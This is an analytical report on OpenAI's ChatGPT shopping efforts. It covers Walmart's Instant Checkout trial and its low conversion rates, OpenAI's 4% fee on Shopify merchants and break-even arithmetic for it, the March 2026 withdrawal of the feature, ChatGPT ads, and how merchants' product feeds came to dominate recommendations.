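Walmart tried Instant Checkout on goods more ordinary than Etsy's, such as vitamins, tools and car supplies. From November 2025, ChatGPT users could buy about 200,000 Walmart products without visiting its website, according to Goodwin's *Walmart* in Search Engine Land. For other products, they had to click through to Walmart's site to pay. These probably included televisions, since PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next* reports that Walmart already knew one-item checkout suited them badly.

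The 200,000 products in the trial were slightly more than a typical Walmart supercenter carries and equal to about 0.04% of the number on Walmart's online marketplace. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI and product design, told an investor conference on March 4, 2026, that a typical supercenter carries 150,000 to 180,000 items and the marketplace has almost half a billion (Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026)).

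When it announced the partnership in October, Walmart (2025) promised that customers could "simply chat and buy," whether they were planning meals or restocking household essentials. Both usually require several products, but Instant Checkout sold one at a time. Dallas Innovates' *Walmart Partners With OpenAI to Bring ChatGPT-Powered Shopping to Customers* reported that carts would come later and that customers would link their Walmart accounts to ChatGPT. On Walmart's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in November, Doug McMillon, then the company's chief executive, told investors that the partnership "starts relatively simplistically with the checkout process" and would become more integrated.

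The two best-selling products were vitamin and protein supplements. Danker guessed that many of these sales began with a question about GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. ChatGPT might advise someone starting one of these drugs to eat more protein, and that person would then buy protein powder from Walmart in the same conversation. Automotive, beauty, home management, hardware and tools together made up more than half of the orders, according to PPC Land.

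### What "three times lower" means

WIRED published Danker's assessment of the trial on March 18, 2026. Modern Retail reported that conversion rates were "three times lower" for products sold inside the chat than for those that required a click to Walmart's website. This means the in-chat rate was one-third of the rate for the others. Walmart did not publish either rate.

Danker compared shoppers who had all found the product in ChatGPT but had to pay in different places, either in ChatGPT or on Walmart's website. The headline of Goodwin's article says that ChatGPT's checkout did worse than Walmart's "website," which could suggest a comparison with everyone who shops there. That would be less fair, because many of those people arrive with a grocery list and would probably buy more often than someone chatting about weight-loss drugs.

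Axios, Modern Retail, PPC Land and Search Engine Land give the ratio without specifying which shoppers each rate counts, which could reverse the result. Suppose ChatGPT shows 10,000 people a phone charger with a link to Walmart. If 1,000 of them click and 30 buy, the conversion rate is 3% of those who clicked. ChatGPT then shows another 10,000 people a charger with a "Buy" button, and 100 of them buy it, which is 1% of those who saw it. The conversion rate in the chat is a third of the rate through the link, even though the chat sold more than three times as many chargers.

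Walmart probably did not make this mistake. It had the full data, Danker called the experience "unsatisfying," and the company dropped it. A retailer selling three times as much through the "Buy" button would have had a strong reason to keep it. But as the example shows, the ratio alone is weak evidence of how many sales Walmart lost.

### Different products and different shoppers

Even if Walmart counted shoppers the same way in both groups, the groups were looking at different products. People buy some products more readily than others, however they pay, so the choice of products could have made the rates differ.

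Suppose Walmart sells only phone chargers and wall shelves through ChatGPT. Of the people who look at a charger, 4% buy it. Only 1% of those who look at a shelf buy it, because shoppers want to measure the wall first. Each rate is the same in the chat as on Walmart's website, so the checkout makes no difference. But most of the shoppers who click through to the website are looking at chargers, and most of those who can pay in the chat are looking at shelves.

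| Where shoppers pay | Looking at chargers | Looking at shelves | Total buyers | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's website | 600, of whom 24 buy | 300, of whom 3 buy | 27 of 900 | 3% |
| Inside ChatGPT | 300, of whom 12 buy | 600, of whom 6 buy | 18 of 900 | 2% |

The products alone make the chat's rate a third lower. If Walmart then found that only 9 of the 900 shoppers in the chat had bought something, it would correctly report a rate one-third of its website's. But the checkout would be responsible only for the fall from 18 buyers to 9, a loss of half the sales in the chat rather than the two-thirds suggested by the headline figure.

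The bias could also run the other way. If the products that required a click included many televisions, which few people buy the first time they see one, the website's products were harder to sell, and the gap for identical products would be even larger than threefold. Without a list of the products in each group, outsiders can't tell which way the comparison is biased.

A better test would use the same products and assign shoppers at random. ChatGPT could show half the people interested in a $20 charger a "Buy" button and the other half a link to Walmart. With enough shoppers, the two halves would be alike in budget, urgency and loyalty to Walmart, so any difference in sales would come from the checkout. Walmart's trial did not work this way, and someone looking for protein powder may differ from someone looking for a television in many ways, including how soon they plan to buy.

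Walmart also did not publish the number of shoppers in either group. If 9 of 300 people bought after clicking out and 3 of 300 bought in the chat, luck could easily explain the difference, but it could not if each group had 300,000 people buying at the same rates. Given Walmart's size, the 200,000 products and the several months of sales, the trial probably had enough shoppers to rule out luck, but this is a guess.

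Without the actual conversion rates, "three times lower" doesn't show how many orders were lost. Among 10,000 shoppers, a fall from 3% to 1% means 200 fewer orders, while a fall from 0.3% to 0.1% means 20 fewer. The ratio also leaves out how much each shopper spent. A shopper on Walmart's website can add a case and a cable to the charger, while a shopper in the chat could buy only the charger, so the gap in revenue per shopper may have been wider than the gap in conversion.

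Despite these problems, the figure is useful evidence against the idea behind Instant Checkout, that people would buy more if they could skip the store's website. If paying in the chat had greatly increased sales, other differences between the groups would have had to outweigh that increase and still produce a threefold gap in the opposite direction. That is possible, but it would require a very lopsided choice of products or a mismatch in which shoppers Walmart counted.

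The result also makes it less likely that either of two other explanations fully explains the low sales. Walmart is a familiar store with a large selection, so a shortage of merchants or an unfamiliar seller did not hold its shoppers back. If ChatGPT's users were only doing research, sales should have been about equally poor among those who clicked out, but they were apparently better, though possibly still low.

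### One order per item

Danker's explanation was that people don't shop at Walmart one item at a time. They add peanut butter to their cart in the app one day and aluminum foil the next, and pay for everything later in the week. Instant Checkout didn't use that cart, so a shopper who found a birthday present in ChatGPT had to pay for it separately from the peanut butter and foil.

Danker told WIRED that customers feared they would receive "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one." Even if each box arrives on time, the shopper has to watch for five deliveries and throw away more cardboard. If two of the products have problems, the shopper has two orders to sort out.

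Separate orders could also cost shoppers more. In the app-store listing for its shopping app, Walmart offers free shipping on eligible orders over $35. A shopper might have $25 of goods in a Walmart cart and find a $20 tub of protein powder in ChatGPT. Together they come to $45 and ship free. If the shopper buys the powder in the chat, neither order reaches $35, and the shopper may have to pay for shipping twice.

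Walmart (2020) removed this minimum for members of Walmart+, its paid membership program, and Danker said that members place most of Walmart's online orders. But he also said that the new features in Walmart's replacement for Instant Checkout would include recognizing members and giving them their better fees. Members who bought in the chat therefore probably risked a shipping charge that they had paid a membership fee to avoid.

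The orders offer some support for this explanation. PPC Land reports that the products that sold well, apart from supplements, tended to be expensive enough to avoid extra shipping or small-order fees, as one would expect if these fees were putting people off cheaper items. It could also be that people mostly ask ChatGPT about more expensive products, since few need advice on buying cheap ones.

Danker had described the problem before the conversion figure became public. At a conference on January 13, he said that "very rarely do we find people buying one item" and that customers constantly think about how many extra boxes they are creating (Walmart's *ICR Conference* (2026)). So he did not come up with this explanation in March to excuse the poor figure, although Walmart may already have seen weak sales by January.

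He did have an interest in blaming the missing cart. In January he was promoting an arrangement with Google in which Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, would take over once a customer had found a product. By March, Walmart was about to put Sparky inside ChatGPT too. When Walmart controls that part of the purchase, it can suggest more products and choose their order, which also lets it sell advertising, a business that brought in $6.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to PPC Land. Walmart would have wanted this control even if Instant Checkout had converted well.

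The explanation also fits some shoppers better than others. Danker said in January that people were mostly using ChatGPT to buy things they purchase rarely and have questions about, not their weekly groceries. He acknowledged that customers sometimes want only one product. Someone who just needs a new phone charger, for example, may be happy to receive it in its own box.

New customers would be a good test of whether the cart was the main problem, because they have no Walmart cart to leave behind and no membership benefits to lose. There should be a fair number of them, since PPC Land reports that ChatGPT brings Walmart new customers at about twice the rate that search engines do. If the cart was the main problem, they should have bought almost as readily in the chat as on the website. The published accounts do not separate new customers from existing ones.

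A shopper who doesn't buy in ChatGPT may still buy from Walmart. Someone who sees protein powder in the chat and already has a Walmart cart can add it in the Walmart app, which avoids the extra box. Unless Walmart can connect the two visits, it will record the ChatGPT visit as one without a purchase.

### What a better design could fix

A cart inside ChatGPT would have solved part of the problem. A shopper who wanted protein powder, vitamins and a shaker bottle could have paid once and received one parcel. The combined order would also have been more likely to qualify for free shipping.

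That would not have helped with the peanut butter and foil already in the shopper's Walmart cart. Walmart can combine the two sets of items only if the shopper logs in to Walmart, which would also let it recognize members and apply their delivery benefits. Danker promised that the new arrangement would do both. He called the existing checkout the "most rudimentary" version of shopping through ChatGPT and told investors that it would be gone within a month.

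Better suggestions could also recover some sales. PPC Land gives the example of a customer who buys a television without being reminded to get HDMI cables, and finds they are missing while setting it up. A store's website can offer the cables beside the television. Instant Checkout could not put both in one order, so even if ChatGPT had reminded the customer, they would have had to buy the cables separately and perhaps receive them in another box.

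PPC Land attributes the gap partly to shoppers not trusting a payment screen inside a chatbot, but it cites no measurements of trust, and the comments it quotes from Danker are about carts and boxes. If shoppers did hesitate to give ChatGPT their card details, more features might not reassure them. They might need to see other people use it without trouble for months.

Many people also start conversations with no intention of buying anything, and a smoother checkout helps only people who have decided to buy. Danker's examples include someone asking how to get red wine out of a carpet. ChatGPT may recommend a stain remover, but the person may already have something under the sink that works.

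In June 2026, Danker said that conversion had risen as Walmart refined the point at which ChatGPT hands customers over to the retailer, according to Modern Retail's *Walmart executives see the promise of AI, but also the costs* (2026). That suggests design was at least part of the problem. He gave no numbers, so it is unknown how much of the threefold gap Walmart has closed.

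## OpenAI's 4% fee on Shopify merchants' sales

When Instant Checkout launched in September 2025, OpenAI said only that merchants would pay a small fee, Fortune (2025) reported. On January 21, 2026, The Information, citing a Shopify spokesperson, reported that OpenAI would take 4% of each sale Shopify merchants made through Instant Checkout, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. OpenAI also confirmed the rate, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*.

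### The terms

The fee was due to start on January 26, on top of Shopify's own charges. It applied only when the shopper paid inside ChatGPT, not when they followed a link and paid on the store's website. Google charged no such fee at the time for checkouts in AI Mode and Gemini, nor did Microsoft for those in Copilot.

Merchants can see the fee for each AI service in their Shopify accounts, but the 4% rate does not appear in Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, last updated in October 2026. Under the terms, Shopify may offer a trial period with a reduced fee or no fee, and a merchant who leaves after the trial cannot have a second one. If a buyer returns an item, the merchant gets the AI service's fee back but not the cost of processing the payment.

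PYMNTS reported that Shopify would turn on free services by default and ask merchants to opt in to any that charged a fee. Merchants who declined could still appear in ChatGPT's answers, with links to their own websites.

Eligible stores also got a free trial, according to *ChatGPT Shopify Sales*, a summary of Shopify's documentation by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. They could use ChatGPT's checkout without the fee for 30 days from their first order. After that, Shopify turned the checkout off unless the merchant agreed to pay. This account is secondhand, but it is consistent with the opt-in rule and the trials in Shopify's later terms.

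If it is right, hardly any merchants paid the fee before OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout. A store that made its first sale on January 26 would have started paying on February 25, a week before news of the retreat broke. At most a few dozen Shopify merchants were selling in ChatGPT by then.

### What an order cost

Merchants had to use Shopify's own payment service to sell inside ChatGPT. Forrester says the service usually charges 2.9% of the order plus $0.30, so the fee is a larger share of small orders.

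| Order | Processing | OpenAI's fee | Total | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.88 | $0.80 | $1.68 | 8.4% |
| $50 | $1.75 | $2.00 | $3.75 | 7.5% |
| $100 | $3.20 | $4.00 | $7.20 | 7.2% |

The better figure for total fees on a $100 order is $7.20. AI CERTs calculates $9.20 because it adds a 2% Shopify charge, which applies when a merchant uses an outside payment processor, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026). Merchants selling in ChatGPT could not use an outside processor.

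The fee may have been slightly more than 4% of the product's price. AI CERTs reports that the 4% applied to the whole payment, including shipping and sales tax. The $40 desk lamp from the background section came to $48.20 with shipping and tax, so OpenAI would have taken $1.93, or 4.8% of the lamp's price. The shop passes the tax on to the state and usually spends the shipping money on delivery, so the fee comes out of what it earns on the lamp.

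AI CERTs also reports that merchants did not get the fee back after a chargeback, so a shop that sold a $100 coat to someone with a stolen card would lose the $4 fee as well as the $100.

### When the fee was worth paying

Whether the fee was worth paying depended on how many of the orders were new. A merchant gains from an order it would otherwise have missed, even after paying 4%, but loses that 4% when the customer would have bought on its website anyway.

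To find the break-even point, let *m* be the merchant's margin before payment costs, *p* the processing cost and *f* OpenAI's fee, all as shares of the order. Let *x* be the share of ChatGPT orders that the merchant would not otherwise have had. Each order in ChatGPT earns *m − p − f*. Without Instant Checkout, the merchant would still have made a share *1 − x* of these sales on its website, earning *m − p* on each. It therefore gains from Instant Checkout if:

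*m − p − f > (1 − x)(m − p)*

This simplifies to:

*x > f / (m − p)*

For a $100 order with a 30% margin, the break-even share is 4 / (30 − 3.2), or about 15%. A merchant that receives 100 such orders through ChatGPT earns $22.80 on each, or $2,280 in total. If 85 of the buyers would have bought from its website anyway, it would have earned $26.80 on each of those orders, or $2,278, so the profit from the 15 new orders just covers the fee on all 100.

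Merchants with thin margins needed far more new customers:

| Margin before payment costs | New orders needed, $100 order | New orders needed, $20 order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% | 16% |
| 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 10% | 59% | 71% |

A merchant with a 7.2% margin on a $100 order would break even only if every order were new, and one with a lower margin would lose money on each sale. Forrester advised merchants to include the cost in their prices or keep products with very little markup out of AI services.

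The margin in this formula is what the merchant has left after paying for the product, packing and delivery. It is usually larger than the net margin, which also subtracts rent, salaries and other costs that one more order doesn't change. TBPN Digest's *ChatGPT launches 4% checkout fee and $60 CPM ads* (2026) warned that the fee threatened merchants with net margins of 3% to 8%. Many of those merchants could still have made money on a new order, but they risked earning less if existing customers started buying through ChatGPT. A shop with $1 million in annual sales and a 5% net margin makes a $50,000 profit. If a tenth of its sales moved to ChatGPT without bringing in new buyers, it would pay OpenAI $4,000, or 8% of that profit.

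Merchants can easily overestimate the number of new orders. An order counts as new only if the shopper would not have followed a free link from ChatGPT and bought on the store's website. Gaining a customer who discovered the store in ChatGPT doesn't by itself justify the fee, because the store could have appeared there with a free link.

If the checkout itself caused Walmart's threefold gap in conversion, and a Shopify store had the same experience, a "Buy" button would have reduced the store's sales, and joining would have been a bad deal even without a fee. A small store with a clumsy website might have done better in the chat than Walmart did, but Walmart's result gave merchants little reason to assume that 15% of their orders would be new.

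The formula also leaves out later purchases. A store pays OpenAI no fee when a new customer returns to buy on the store's own website, so a coffee roaster could afford to lose a little money on the first bag. But a store usually needs permission to send the marketing emails that bring customers back, and Shopify warns in its terms that a store's marketing sign-up may not be available when people buy through an AI service.

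### The debate over the price

People who defended the fee compared it with what merchants pay elsewhere. Max Sinclair of Azoma.ai called it "a bargain, considering Amazon's 8-15% referral fees," ChannelX (2026) reported. This comparison slightly understates the cost of selling through ChatGPT, because Amazon's fee covers payment processing and the 4% doesn't. With processing included, merchants paid about half of Amazon's highest rate in that range on a $100 ChatGPT sale, but only slightly less than its lowest. On a $20 sale, they paid more than the lowest rate. People also go to Amazon to buy things, while many ChatGPT users only want information.

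*Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (Choudhary, 2026) cites an email from Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, who noted that small US merchants already pay about as much for card processing and that Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in installments, charged merchants even more in its early days in the US. But processors and Klarna collect the merchant's money for their fees. OpenAI's 4% came on top of those payment costs, so only additional sales could justify it.

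Jones expected those sales because shoppers in a chat already know what they want, and he called the fee "essentially a toll" on their value. ChannelX cited Adobe data suggesting that shoppers from AI services are about 30% more likely to buy. But Adobe tracks visits to retailers' websites, and merchants could get those visitors from ChatGPT without paying the fee.

Critics thought merchants would pay OpenAI for sales to customers they already had. TBPN Digest argued that the fee gave OpenAI leverage to steer existing demand through its own app. For example, someone who has bought the same $20 bag of coffee for years might ask ChatGPT to order another. The roaster would then owe OpenAI $0.80, or 4% of the sale.

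Advertising is also a useful comparison, since merchants buy ads to find new customers. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*, OpenAI later promoted the results of an online shop whose ChatGPT ads brought in three times their cost in sales. The shop spent about $33 on ads for every $100 in sales from them, while the fee would have been $4. With a 30% margin, it would lose more than $6 on each $100 order after processing costs, unless the buyers came back.

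Ads may bring in a larger share of new customers, though. A technology company working with OpenAI found that new customers made up over 80% of the visitors from ChatGPT ads. If they also made up 80% of the sales, each $100 sale to a new customer would cost about $42 in advertising. The 4% fee would be cheaper if at least one in ten ChatGPT orders came from a new customer.

The fee was therefore reasonable for a merchant with decent margins if Instant Checkout brought in sales that a link would not. OpenAI never published evidence of such additional sales. Shopifreaks criticized OpenAI for charging merchants before it had won market share, and the timing does look poor, since Google and Microsoft were charging nothing extra.

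The fee was probably not the main reason so few Shopify merchants joined. Shopify's president counted about a dozen in March, and that count included merchants selling through Gemini and Copilot. If the 4% fee had been the main obstacle, many more stores should have been selling through those two services.

### From sales fees to advertising

Ordinary Shopify merchants stopped paying the fee when purchases moved to their own websites. On March 24, 2026, Shopify promised "no transaction fees beyond standard processing rates," according to Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT*. A $100 order that began in ChatGPT then cost the merchant $3.20 in processing fees, the same as any other order on its website.

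OpenAI could probably have kept charging a commission. Shopify shows merchants which orders came from AI services, so it could have calculated a 4% fee on those from ChatGPT. Its October terms still allow it to charge fees on such orders. But merchants who were used to free links from ChatGPT would have had little reason to accept a new charge for them.

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, another way to earn money from people looking for products. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*, the ads appear below answers, labeled as sponsored, and were first shown to US users of the free version and of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI says the ads do not influence the answers.

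Ads suit a service where many people browse and few buy. In the earlier lamp example, a 4% fee on the $800 in sales would bring OpenAI $32. TBPN Digest put the early price of ChatGPT ads at $60 per thousand views, so showing the lamp as an ad to the same 10,000 people would bring in $600. A lamp shop wouldn't keep paying $600 to make $800 in sales, but even at a tenth of that price, OpenAI would earn $60, nearly twice the fee.

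Within two months of its US launch, the ad business had more than 600 advertisers and annualized revenue of over $100 million. At the end of August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

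In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had climbed from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that this pace might reflect a holiday peak. To earn $3 billion a year from a 4% fee, OpenAI would have needed $75 billion in annual sales through Instant Checkout.

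These rates project recent income over 12 months, so they overstate what a fast-growing business has earned so far. If the rate rose steadily between the announcements and stays at $3 billion through December, OpenAI will earn roughly $900 million from ads in 2026. That is far less than the $2.5 billion it expected in April, according to The Daily Upside, and under 3% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue it has projected for the year. The ad figures cover all advertisers, so only part of this money comes from shopping.

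In its August announcement, OpenAI listed advertising as part of its business alongside subscriptions, products for companies and charges for developers who use its models. It did not mention fees on purchases.

Ads carry a risk for merchants that the 4% fee did not, because merchants pay for ads even if nobody buys, but would have owed the fee only on sales. TBPN Digest reported that early advertisers received only counts of views and clicks, so they could not tell whether an ad had led to a sale. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn in late August that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads.

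## The March 2026 retreat and the relaunched shopping experience

Over about three weeks in March 2026, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout and changed its description of the replacement. On March 4, The Information reported that users would no longer buy directly from the product listings in ChatGPT's search results. An OpenAI spokesperson said checkouts would move to ChatGPT apps, which are interactive services that other companies run inside ChatGPT.

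In an investor session that began at 6:20 p.m. Eastern time that evening, Walmart's Daniel Danker called the in-chat checkout "a very temporary moment in time" and said it would disappear within a month, according to Walmart's transcript. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* gives March 4 as the day OpenAI removed the feature for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. But Danker was still describing it as something customers could use. Either OpenAI withdrew it from different retailers at different times, or Forrester used the date the news came out.

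On March 6, OpenAI told Digital Commerce 360 that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps." Shopify merchants' products stayed in ChatGPT after the "Buy" button disappeared. Shopify confirmed to Forrester the same day that it was still sending the product listings, although its web page about selling in ChatGPT now redirected to its homepage.

OpenAI then argued that apps would give merchants more control over purchases, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*, which relayed a second report by The Information on March 11. By March 20, OpenAI had confirmed to CNBC that it was ending Instant Checkout, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*.

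Apps were less prominent in the March 24 announcement. OpenAI now said that merchants could use their own checkouts, and it offered apps to those who wanted "deeper integrations." This made a big difference to small stores, because a shop that already has a website with a checkout may never have the staff to build and maintain an app.

### Two accounts of the reason

OpenAI said publicly that it pulled back because the first version of Instant Checkout lacked "flexibility." It did not list what was missing, but the word fits a checkout without carts, discount codes or loyalty accounts.

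The other explanation comes from one unnamed person familiar with the project, who told The Information that OpenAI's staff had realized people were researching products in ChatGPT but not using it to buy them. The Information described the reasons for the change as unclear. Some later coverage presented this person's account as a company finding. Search Engine Land, for example, wrote that "OpenAI found" this pattern. The claim is believable because Etsy and Walmart reported weak sales on the record, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

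Both explanations could be true. A shopper with a 20% discount code might research a coat in ChatGPT, find nowhere to enter the code, and then buy the coat on the store's website. OpenAI's staff would see someone who researched but did not buy, when the cause was an inflexible checkout.

Outside analysts were blunter about the product's quality. Emily Pfeiffer of Forrester said that adding merchants was complex and that Instant Checkout often malfunctioned, according to ForkLog. Bob Hetu of Gartner, another research firm, said OpenAI had underestimated how hard transactions would be. OpenAI had an obvious interest in using a milder word, "flexibility," because it still needed these retailers' product data.

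### Scaled back, paused or ended

News outlets described the change differently. The Information's headline used "scales back," Retail Systems called it a "pause," and CNBC reported it as an end. On March 24, a spokesperson said OpenAI was "deprioritizing" Instant Checkout as a standalone feature, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's plans to make ChatGPT more like Amazon aren't going so well*.

Instant Checkout ended for most shoppers and stores. Someone who found a sweater from a Shopify store in ChatGPT now paid on the store's website, and Walmart replaced the checkout with its own app. But OpenAI only scaled back its wider plans, and some purchases inside ChatGPT continued. According to DigitalToday, users had been able to pay for Instacart groceries in ChatGPT since December 2025 by linking their Instacart accounts. OpenAI's documentation also still offered Instant Checkout to approved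 partners after the relaunch.

"Paused" was a reasonable guess in early March, when OpenAI might still have brought Instant Checkout back with a cart and more merchants. It fits less well now, because OpenAI returned to payments in November with a wallet for agents that buy on merchants' own websites.

### Looking for a lounge chair under $300

The new shopping features reached ChatGPT's free, Go, Plus and Pro users in the week of March 24. OpenAI illustrated them with a search for a lounge chair in a particular style. The example below uses a similar request, with invented prices.

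A shopper photographs a low wooden chair in a café, uploads the picture and asks for something similar under $300. ChatGPT looks for similar chairs and shows pictures of them with prices. It may also use what it has saved about the shopper from earlier chats, such as a dislike of leather.

The shopper can then narrow the results by typing "nothing wider than 30 inches" or "lighter wood." This helps people who recognize what they want only when they see it and would struggle to describe a café chair in a search box. But ChatGPT can misread a request. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a dog owner who once said they disliked clowns but might have been open to a clown costume. If ChatGPT leaves out such an option, the shopper has to notice the omission before they can ask for it.

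Next, the shopper asks ChatGPT to compare three of the chairs. ChatGPT shows them side by side with their prices, features and a summary of reviews. *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) had described a slower feature that asks clarifying questions, searches the web and writes a buying guide. In the relaunch, OpenAI promised comparisons in seconds.

Selecting a chair shows more details and, if several stores sell it, a list of those stores. The first answer might have shown $285, the price at the first store listed. Another store further down may offer the same chair for $269 with a "Best price" label.

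The shopper follows the link to the cheaper store and pays there. If the store runs on Shopify, its checkout can open in a browser window within the ChatGPT app. On the store's site, the shopper can add a footstool or use a discount code, neither of which was possible in Instant Checkout. But the shopper can't confirm that the order is within the $300 limit until the store shows the total, and shipping of $45 could bring it to $314 before tax.

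OpenAI has added to these features since March. By the end of October, shoppers could save products in folders and use a selfie to generate a picture of themselves wearing the clothes. The picture does not show whether the clothes will fit, and OpenAI advises people to check the merchant's measurements.

### Where the products come from

ChatGPT gets its product information from merchants' data and from web pages. With the relaunch, OpenAI extended the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it had first used for checkout, to carry product feeds and promotions. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were already supplying data this way on March 24.

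A merchant's product can now reach ChatGPT by several routes:

| Route | What the merchant has to do |
|---|---|
| Its own feed | Apply to OpenAI and send the data |
| A provider such as Salesforce or Stripe | Send the data through a system it may already use |
| Shopify Catalog | Nothing extra |
| Etsy | Nothing extra |
| The open web | Publish a product page that ChatGPT can find |

Salesforce sells software that many large retailers use to run their online stores, so it already holds their product data. Stripe also holds product data for some of the merchants whose payments it handles. A retailer that connects through either company doesn't have to build a separate connection to ChatGPT.

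A feed lets the merchant report changes itself. A furniture store that cuts the price of a chair from $340 to $290 for the weekend can tell OpenAI on Friday morning. Without a feed, the store has to hope that ChatGPT reads its page again before the sale ends on Sunday.

Getting a direct feed accepted has been slow. In September 2026, OpenAI was keeping applicants on a waitlist and planned to let stores connect their own feeds later in the year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*. OpenAI had also brought merchants into Instant Checkout one at a time, but the relaunch reduced the problem because a store on the waitlist can still appear in ChatGPT through its web pages.

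### How much the results depend on feeds

Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* (September 2026) provides the best evidence on this question. Profound sells tools that track how often AI services show a company's products. Every day it enters its customers' prompts into ChatGPT and uses the network logs to label each recommended product as coming from a web search or a feed.

On July 10, the share of recommendations from merchants' feeds jumped from 8.26% to 61.54%, and by early September it was about 65%. Profound's daily series covers about 1.76 million prompt runs in July, half of its total for the month. In an earlier sample of about 810,000 product listings, Profound traced only 12.7% to merchants' feeds.

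Profound also writes that feeds overtook web search in August, rather than July, because that statement uses monthly figures. If feeds' share was about 8% for the first nine days of July and about 62% for the other 22, the average for the month was roughly 46%, just under half.

The likely cause is a new model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on July 9 and rolled out over the following day. The timing is persuasive, but as of early September OpenAI had not linked the two, and Search Engine Journal found no shopping changes in its release notes for those dates. OpenAI could also have changed the shopping system separately on the same day.

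Profound looked at 687 customers whose products appeared in ChatGPT every day from July 7 to 12. It found that 450 of them lost at least a third of their visibility between the three days before the change and the three days from July 10, while only 67 gained that much. These customers are not a random sample of stores, and the daily requirement excluded stores that vanished completely on July 10 or appeared for the first time.

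Profound's statistical model explains 83% of the differences in how much visibility these 517 customers gained or lost. Much of that fit is close to arithmetic, so it is not strong proof that the switch to feeds caused the swings. A product can appear only through a web search or a feed, so a store that loses web appearances without gaining feed appearances must become less visible. The model is better at showing where the losses occurred than why ChatGPT changed its sources.

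The ten most mentioned merchants' share of mentions rose from 22.5% to 41.8%, while the number of different merchants fell from 13,524 to 10,607. Someone looking for a lounge chair was therefore more likely to see the same few big retailers. Profound estimates that Shopify supplies about 35% of the recommendations that come from feeds, which gives small stores on Shopify a way to appear. It is harder for a small furniture workshop with its own website and no feed to appear.

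Profound concludes that ChatGPT will not consider a brand for about 65% of recommendations unless the brand has a feed. This goes too far, because a chair maker without a feed can still appear if its chairs are in Wayfair's feed. Any sale would then go through Wayfair, probably at a lower margin than on the maker's own site. Profound also has a commercial reason to make brands worry about their visibility.

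The public relations firm 5W ran 34,637 prompts and found even greater concentration in cosmetics, where four retailers accounted for 85.2% of results (Torossian, 2026, *ChatGPT Shopping*). A few chains also sell a large share of cosmetics in physical stores, so some of this concentration may reflect the market.

None of these studies measures whether shoppers buy anything. Profound enters prompts automatically, and a program that asks for a chair never needs one.

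Most data on real visitors to stores' websites predate the relaunch. Adobe found that traffic from AI services to retail sites was nearly eight times as high in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, TechInformed reported. Salesforce found that visitors from AI search services were nine times as likely to buy as visitors from social media, but social media is a low baseline because many people who tap a link there were not shopping.

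An analysis of 973 online stores with more than $20 billion in revenue found that ChatGPT played a limited role in online shopping but did better with complex products that people need a lot of information about, according to ResponseSource's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping*. That suits a service built around comparison, since people have many more questions when choosing a mattress than when buying paper towels.

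### Ranking, prices and what OpenAI discloses

OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects products independently, that the results are not ads and that partnerships do not influence them. It says the selection is based mainly on product data from merchants and outside providers, other web content, its safety rules, and what the model would have answered before searching. The last of these could favor established products, because a chair that people have written about for ten years is more likely to be in the model's training data than one that went on sale last month.

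OpenAI still does not publish how much each factor counts, or how often ChatGPT uses feeds instead of the web. As with Instant Checkout, a merchant can rank higher simply because its feed is more complete, so a store without a feed can lose its place to Target even if OpenAI fully keeps its promise about partnerships.

Product labels also call for some caution. ChatGPT may label a chair "Budget-friendly" because reviewers often mention good value, even if cheaper chairs are available. In October, OpenAI was testing more specific labels, including "best all-rounder" and "best for beginners" (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Testing New Product Labels On ChatGPT Results*). Shoppers could easily assume that someone who had tried the products chose these labels, but ChatGPT generates them from the information it has, and OpenAI does not guarantee them. OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews and ratings either,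 so a seller who posts fake praise on public websites might improve the summary shoppers see.

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that price changes can take time to reach ChatGPT. It says it is working on faster updates but doesn't say how long the delay lasts or what share of prices are wrong. Shoppers can report mistakes.

Shoppers can't detect some of the errors caused by outdated prices. If ChatGPT lists a chair at $280 and the store charges $310, the shopper finds out after clicking. But if the store has just cut the price from $320 to $290 and ChatGPT still has the old price, it may leave the chair out of a search for chairs under $300, and the shopper never learns that it was an option. Under Instant Checkout, the merchant's systems corrected the price before payment, but such a correction can't restore a product that ChatGPT has already left out of a comparison, and comparing products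 is now the main thing ChatGPT offers shoppers. More use of feeds should reduce these errors, though Profound measured only where the products came from, not whether their prices were correct.

### Business Hub and Business Agents

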